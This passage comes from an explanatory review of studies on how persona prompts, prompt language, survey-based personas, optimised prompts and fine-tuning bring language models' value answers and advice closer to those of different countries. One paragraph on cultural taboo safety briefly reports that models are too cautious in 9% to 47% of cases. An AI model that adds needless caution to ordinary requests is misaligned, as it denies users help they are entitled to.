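For China, Japan and South Korea, the questionnaire gain combines the effects of persona and prompt language, because the analysis compares default answers in English with role-play answers in the local language. Singapore is the only country for which both sets of answers were in English.

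People's own questionnaire answers are also a poor guide to what they prioritise in a specific situation. Yao and colleagues compared how people ordered pairs of values, such as self-direction and conformity, on the questionnaire and in specific situations. The order matched for about 53% of the pairs they could compare, when guessing would get 50%. The order also depended on the topic. Conformity had more weight than self-direction in questions about law, rights and social justice (0.201 against 0.153). Self-direction had much more weight in questions about personal life choices (0.361 against 0.115).

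The 53% figure may be too low, because GPT-5.4 assigned each value that participants chose to one of Schwartz's ten, and any mistakes would push the figure towards 50%. The figure also describes individuals, and much of the variation between one person's answers could cancel out in a national average. A country's survey results might therefore predict its people's typical priorities in particular situations better than a person's questionnaire predicts their own. Even so, a model that reproduced someone's questionnaire perfectly would be a poor guide to what that person would put first in a real dilemma.

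A test with social robots also found no benefit from a cultural cue. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) measured how well models' judgements followed the expected cultural ordering, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The models scored about 0.05 overall, both with a plain prompt and with one that included a cue about the robot's cultural setting. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.056 to −0.111 with the cue. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help either, with an overall score of −0.079.

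The evidence on stories is more favourable, but it concerns everyday objects instead of values. In *MAKIEVAL*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had seven models write texts of about 50 words in 13 languages, for example about a person from China having dinner. They looked up the dishes, books and other items the texts mentioned and calculated what share came from the right country. In one example, the meal was Peking duck in an English text but rice and grilled meat in an Arabic one.

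Zhao and colleagues found that the models tended to show more cultural awareness in English, much as personas usually worked best in English in the surveys. They also found that models align more with culturally related languages, so English isn't always the best choice. The open models wrote so badly in Hausa and Yoruba, often off topic, that the researchers dropped both languages.

### Advice on personal dilemmas

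Advice is closer than survey answers to what people ask chatbots for. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, by the independent researcher Pruthvinath Jeripity Venkata, uses ten dilemmas that each end with "What should I do?" In one, the user's family has found an educated, financially stable match for them to marry, but the user feels no connection. In another, a student hates the degree that their parents took out loans to pay for.

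Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered each dilemma in English with no country named, in the local language, in English with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in the local language with that sentence. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The default advice in English scored 4.23. These are the averages for the eight countries where the local language wasn't English:

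| Country | Language alone | Country named, in English | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3.15 | 3.05 | 2.93 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Russia | 4.02 | 3.85 | 4.00 |
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.02 | 4.27 |
| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.77 | 3.87 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.50 | 3.52 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.40 | 4.15 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.50 | 3.63 |
| Average | 3.91 | 3.70 | 3.73 |

Naming the country in English shifted the advice most on average, and adding the local language had no further effect. Both fixes therefore affect advice as well as questionnaire answers. India is unusual because Hindi alone had almost the full effect. Venkata notes that formal Hindi may simply sound more deferential than casual English, and all the translations came from Google Translate.

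The shifts were also modest. Every score in the table except India's is at least 3.5, which is on the individualist side of the scale. One of the scoring models rated how strongly the advice stressed personal autonomy, and the average was about 4.6 out of 5.

The two models that scored the advice agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.575), may share the biases of the models they were judging, and were told the user's country, which could have swayed their scores. The Nigerian results provide a rough check on this last problem. The English prompt that named no country was the same for Nigeria and the United States, and the advice scored 4.17 when the scorers were told the user was Nigerian and 4.23 when they were told the user was American. The label made little difference there, so the drop to 3.78 when the user mentioned Nigeria probably reflects a real change in the advice.

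It is much less clear how far the advice is from local values. Venkata reports that the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the WVS data, with gaps of 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. The gap was 1.85 for Nigeria, while for Japan the advice was 0.43 points less individualist.

These figures depend on survey values that don't match the method described. The study should convert each country's average to a 1-to-5 scale in proportion to its position on the survey's own scale. On the four-point question about religion, Americans average 2.30 and Russians 2.46, which would convert to 2.7 and 2.9, but the study's table has 3.28 and 3.57. Japan's value for the same question is 5.00, which would require every respondent to call religion not at all important.

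The question numbers look wrong too. The study uses questions 45 and 71 for divorce and deference to authority, but in the seventh-wave questionnaire they are about greater respect for authority and confidence in the government. The size of the gaps, including the exception for Japan, is therefore weak evidence. The differences between the prompts are more reliable because they don't depend on the survey.

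Even with accurate survey values, a national average would be a doubtful target for personal advice. One user in the study tells the model that her husband expects her to give up her career and that she doesn't want to. Advice that put the average opinion in her country ahead of her stated wishes would score better against the survey but might well serve her worse. Venkata acknowledges that the study measures how models behave, not what users want.

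### Three uses and what they need

A model used in place of survey respondents has to reproduce the range of opinion in a population, including its minorities. In one of many tests of persona prompts for this purpose, Yao and colleagues found that role-play helped but couldn't replace people, partly because the simulated answers varied less than real ones. The simulated answers were also closer to those of people aged 18 to 44 than to those of older participants, and closer to what participants thought their community valued than to what they valued themselves. Random subsets of the real participants matched the full sample better, though they had an advantage because they were part of it.

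Changing the prompt language has been less promising. *Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys* (2025) tried prompts in English and Spanish with detailed profiles of respondents, and its most consistently effective prompt was in English. That prompt also included five example answers and asked the model to explain its reasoning, so its effectiveness may not be due to the language.

To help a user from a particular country, a model needs to know local customs, apply them when they matter and still respect what the user wants. Venkata tested changing the prompt language and stating the user's country, but not a persona prompt. A persona is an odd fit for this task, since a Korean user asking for marriage advice isn't asking the model to pretend to be Korean.

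*The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that recognise a taboo but fail to act on it. They failed 64% to 92% of the test's cultural traps, depending on the model and on whether the prompt was in English, Chinese or Spanish. They were also too cautious in 9% to 47% of cases. The models tended to be more careful about taboos from cultures distant from the prompt language, so a user who switches languages may get a different level of caution without getting better advice. Miao and colleagues found a similar gap, but their conversations deliberately avoided sensitive topics.

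A model that interviews people or summarises what they value has to report what those particular people think, so closeness to a national average is the wrong goal. None of the studies discussed here tests whether a persona prompt or a change of language makes a model a better interviewer. Rystrøm and colleagues used invented interviews with no real interviewee. The nearest evidence on summaries comes from Johnson and colleagues, who found that GPT-3's summaries sometimes reversed the position of the original text, but GPT-3 is long out of date.

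A persona could even do harm, because a model told to think like a typical Jordanian might use typical Jordanian opinions to fill the gaps in an interview. Two of Yao's participants, one from Singapore and one from China, wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean cared about accurate, verifiable information, while the Chinese participant cared about public safety and social order. A careless summary that recorded only their shared conclusion would make their values look the same.

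Inferring values from the replies users prefer is also risky. Yao and colleagues examined existing conversations about values and controversial subjects in which users had explained why they preferred one reply to another. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the user's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness.

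## What works better than naming the country?

Telling a model what people in a country believe usually brings its answers closer to theirs than naming the country alone does. Researchers have done this by describing real respondents or by putting survey answers in the prompt. Others have used software to rewrite the instruction, or have trained the model further. The gain over a plain persona prompt ranges from close to zero to large, and is hardest to interpret when the extra information comes from the same survey as the test.

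### Personas built from real respondents

A plain persona prompt leaves the model to work out what a typical Ghanaian thinks. Abels and colleagues supply the opinions themselves, one respondent at a time:

1. They draw a respondent at random from the country's WVS sample and look up that person's answers to the ten cultural map questions.
2. They replace each answer with a sentence that begins with "You". A language model has written one such sentence for every possible answer.
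3. They give the model the sentences as a persona, ask it a different survey question and record the probability of each option.
4. They repeat this for many respondents and average the probabilities.

If three Moldovan personas give "very important" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the estimate for Moldova is their average, 0.53. With more personas, the estimate reflects how common each mix of opinions is among real Moldovans.

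The sentences have to be narrow. Given "You think homosexuality is never justifiable", a model may answer as if the person were conservative about everything. Sentences worded to discourage this led to smaller errors than sentences that weren't.

Abels and colleagues compared the personas with the country prompt in the test described earlier, which used twelve models and 35 other WVS questions. For most combinations of model and country, the value personas predicted the national averages more accurately. They also did better than personas based on traits such as age, gender and education. The gains were largest for countries such as Ghana, where the country prompt did worst, so the gap in accuracy between Ghana and the United Kingdom narrowed substantially. Larger models tended to make better use of the personas.

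Adding the respondent's nationality to the ten opinions made only a modest difference, which suggests that the opinions already contain much of what the model would infer from nationality. One of the ten, the index of political priorities, improved predictions for Japan and Sweden but made them worse for Colombia and Puerto Rico. Rewording the instruction mattered less. Abels and colleagues tried 14 versions of the country prompt, including one that asked for a prediction, as the forecasting prompt does, and found only modest differences.

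The main drawback is that every persona needs its own query. Accuracy rose quickly with the first few personas and then levelled off, so a small sample may be enough.

Value personas produce more varied answers than a country prompt, but still much less varied ones than real respondents give. A higher temperature adds variety but, as shown earlier, distorts the average, so Abels and colleagues add a correction that keeps it fixed:

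q_k ∝ p_k^(1/T) × exp(β × r_k)

Here p_k is the model's probability for option k, r_k is that option's number on the scale, and T is the temperature. The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. A computer searches for the β that restores the original average. This made-up example uses a five-point scale and a temperature of 2:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
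| Model's probabilities | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 3.84 | 0.47 |
| Higher temperature only | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 3.58 | 1.13 |
| With the correction | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 3.84 | 0.91 |

Abels and colleagues set the temperature for each question using the other questions. The spread of the calibrated answers was much closer to that of people's answers. Calibration leaves the predicted average unchanged.

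### Survey answers as examples

An older and simpler method puts the survey answers in the prompt. *Self-Alignment* (Choenni and Shutova, 2025) tested it on five models that newer ones have since replaced, including Llama 3 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each prompt began with five completed statements, such as "I have no confidence in the press" and "I have complete confidence in the courts". The model then had to complete a similar statement about the government. The five examples gave the majority answers in the target country, and software chose those worded most like the test statement.

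Without examples, Llama 3 8B did not always match the American majority on 117 of 237 statements. Adding examples made its answers match more often on 73% of these and less often on 18%. The method also worked in other languages. With Romanian prompts and Romanian survey answers, Llama improved on 76% of the statements it had got wrong.

These percentages may overstate how well the method works. Choenni and Shutova did not apply it to the statements that Llama already got right every time, where examples could only have made the answers worse. Their comparison prompt also named no country, so the results don't show whether five survey answers are more useful than a country's name.

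Xu, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, made that comparison with Llama 3 8B and 18 countries. Their score compares the model's answers with each country's most common answers to the WVS questions:

score = 100 × (1 − distance / largest possible distance)

The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two sets of answers. Adding five survey examples to a persona prompt raised the average score by only 1.1 points, but the effect differed greatly by country:

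| Country | Persona prompt | Persona prompt and survey examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bolivia | 60.4 | 68.8 |
| Thailand | 67.1 | 74.3 |
| India | 63.1 | 69.3 |
| China | 65.5 | 71.0 |
| Nigeria | 60.5 | 58.6 |
| Australia | 69.5 | 64.3 |
| United States | 70.3 | 65.0 |
| Average of 18 countries | 66.2 | 67.3 |

The model's match improved for twelve countries and worsened for six. As with plain persona prompts, some of the largest declines were for countries it already matched well. The American result is particularly odd because the examples were real American majority answers, yet they made the model match Americans less well.

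The format of respondents' answers in a prompt seems to matter. Abels and colleagues found substantially larger errors when they gave their models the answers as examples than when they wrote the same information as descriptions.

### Instructions written by software

Software can also search for a better instruction than a person would write. Eren and colleagues used DSPy, a programming framework that optimises prompts. One language model proposes instructions, and the model under test uses each one to answer the ten map questions for many countries. The software keeps the instruction that brings the model closest to those countries on average. The final instruction differs between countries only in the country's name.

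They tried two search methods, each with a small and a large model proposing the instructions. The best combination, a method called MIPROv2 with GPT-OSS-120B as the proposer, gave these average distances on the cultural map:

| Model | "You are a citizen of X" | Optimised instruction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.97 | 1.35 | +39% |
| Llama 4 | 2.01 | 0.82 | −59% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 2.01 | 1.50 | −25% |
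| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.69 | 1.37 | −19% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.78 | 1.36 | −23% |

For Llama 4, the better instruction more than halved the distance, so the plain sentence had drawn out only part of what the model could do. But optimisation is not a safe default, because across the five models and four combinations of method and proposer, the optimised instruction beat the plain sentence in only 8 of 20 cases, including all four for Llama 4.

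Masoud, Ferianc and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning*, optimised a prompt made of numbers instead of text. A model turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers before processing it. They searched directly for a set of ten such lists for each country and placed it before the question. They kept the set that brought the model's scores closest to the country's published Hofstede scores. Each search took about 24 hours on average on one powerful graphics processor.

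In tests of four small models on Saudi Arabia, the United States, China and India, the tuned prompts reduced the error on Hofstede's survey in 15 of 16 combinations of model and country. This is unsurprising because the search selected prompts for reducing that error. The errors also depend on Hofstede's unpublished constants. On the World Values Survey (WVS), which the search had not used, hand-written cultural examples had a smaller error than the tuned prompts in 9 of 16 combinations, including all four for Saudi Arabia. The tuned prompts were better at ranking the countries in the right order, with higher rank agreement in 12 of 16.

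### Is the model only returning the survey?

If a method gives the model survey answers, the model may do well simply by repeating them. In the extreme case, a prompt could state that 80% of Jordanians call religion very important and then ask how important religion is to Jordanians. A correct reply would show only that the model can use information in the prompt.

None of these methods is that crude, but they keep the input and the test apart in different ways:

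| Method | Information that goes in | What the test uses | Needs a survey of the country? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value personas | Respondents' answers to ten WVS questions | 35 other WVS questions, same countries | Yes |
| Survey examples | Majority answers to five similar WVS questions | Another WVS question, same country | Yes |
| Optimised instruction | Map positions of four-fifths of the countries | The same ten questions, remaining countries | No |
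| Tuned soft prompts | The country's Hofstede scores | Hofstede's survey and the WVS | Yes |

The objection applies most strongly to the survey examples, because the software is designed to choose questions that resemble the test question. If most people in a country distrust the press and parliament, a model needs little cultural knowledge to guess that they distrust the government too. One of Llama's explanations described an even cruder pattern of agreeing with a statement if the previous ones had been agreed with.

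The value personas have a milder version of the problem. By a rough count, 9 of the 35 test questions are closely related to a question used to build the persona. A persona who says that God is very important will probably also call religion important, attend services, trust religious institutions and identify as religious. Views on abortion and homosexuality help predict views on divorce and suicide, happiness helps predict life satisfaction, and signing petitions helps predict joining boycotts and demonstrations. But the personas did better than the country prompt on most questions, so these nine can't account for the whole gain.

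A stronger version of the objection is that the language model may be unnecessary, since anyone with the respondents' ten answers could fit an ordinary statistical model to predict the other 35. Abels and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Miranda and Balbi in which adding people's value positions to the prompt gave better overall predictions than random forests, a standard statistical method. That study covered only the United States, the country language models represent best, so the same comparison for Ghana would be more informative.

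The objection is weaker when the test comes from outside the survey. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used WVS data to predict answers to crash dilemmas, such as whether a car should spare the young or the old. For each country they wrote four personas in the local language, representing younger people, middle-aged people, older people and the country as a whole. Their method, DISCA, moves the model's preference towards the four personas' average. It then pulls each decision towards those it has already made for that country.

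DISCA reduced the distance from human preferences in 20 countries by 10% to 24% for six of seven open models, and by 3% for the smallest. It used the countries' answers to the dilemmas only to score the results, so it can't have simply repeated them. Opinions from a values survey therefore carry some information about other moral choices. The percentages compare DISCA with a model that received no information about the country, so they don't show how much DISCA improves on a plain persona prompt. A single paragraph describing the country's average values had little effect on the model, which supports using several different personas.

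The WVS data that DISCA uses cover about 66 countries and territories. For a country with no survey, a researcher can't build value personas or find real answers to use as examples. They could still use an optimised instruction, because Eren and colleagues tested theirs on countries that the search had not seen. The other options are a plain persona prompt and a forecasting prompt. But nobody could measure how well any of these worked without the missing survey. A short new survey might help more. The value personas need answers to only ten questions, and the early levelling-off suggests that a modest sample could be enough.

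### Training the model instead

Further training changes the model itself, so it could in principle correct errors that no prompt can fix. Xu and colleagues' method, CultureSPA, needs no survey answers. They had Llama 3 8B write about 13,000 new questions modelled on 260 from the WVS, then answer them with and without a country in the prompt. Whenever naming the country changed the answer, they trained the model on the answer it had given under that country's persona.

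Llama's average score was 62.29 with no country in the prompt, 66.22 with a plain persona prompt, and 68.01 with the same persona prompt after training. Naming the country thus produced more than two-thirds of the total gain. Xu and colleagues achieved most of the remaining gain without training by asking the model to consider how the country's culture relates to others, which raised its score to 67.50. With that prompt, training added at most 0.27 points.

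Training helped Mistral 7B more, raising its score with a plain persona prompt from 61.7 to 65.8. The benefit of training therefore depends on how well the original model responds to a persona. The gain may also be specific to the WVS. *ACE-Align* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied CultureSPA to Llama 3.1 8B and tested it mostly on a different international survey, the ISSP, with prompts that named a country and one other trait, as in "German man". CultureSPA raised the average score only slightly, from 81.25 to 81.61.

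Luo and colleagues got better results by training a model on people's actual answers. Their method compares groups that differ in one trait, such as rural and urban women with the same education and marital status. It trains the model to vary its answers between these groups as the real answers vary, and to give each group's most common answer. The average score rose to 85.87, 4.6 points above the same persona prompt without training.

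The choice of survey may also account for part of this gain. Luo and colleagues trained on the WVS and tested 11 countries on the ISSP, where the average gain was 3.7 points. For Egypt, Ethiopia and Nigeria, they had to use WVS data held back from training, where the gain was 7.9 points. These three countries started with lower scores and had more room to improve, so the choice of survey may not explain the whole difference. Still, a gain of 3.7 points on a separate survey is good evidence that the model learned more than the answers to particular questions.

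Correcting a model for some groups can make it worse for others. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele trained Bielik, a Polish model, on the five groups whose answers it had matched worst. The training took under 15 minutes and cut the error by 16.8%, and all five groups improved. The worst-matched groups were older Americans before training and older Chinese people afterwards.

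Choosing a model built for the region is not a reliable alternative. The three smaller regional models that Wedgwood and colleagues tested in 2026 did no better than the best general ones. Czolgowski and Iyasele found no home advantage either. They compared Bielik, Google's Gemma 3 12B and the Chinese model Qwen3-4B on respondents from the models' three home countries. Of the nine model-country pairs, Qwen3-4B on China had the largest error. But Qwen3-4B was also the smallest of the three, and a fair test would compare regional and general models of the same size.
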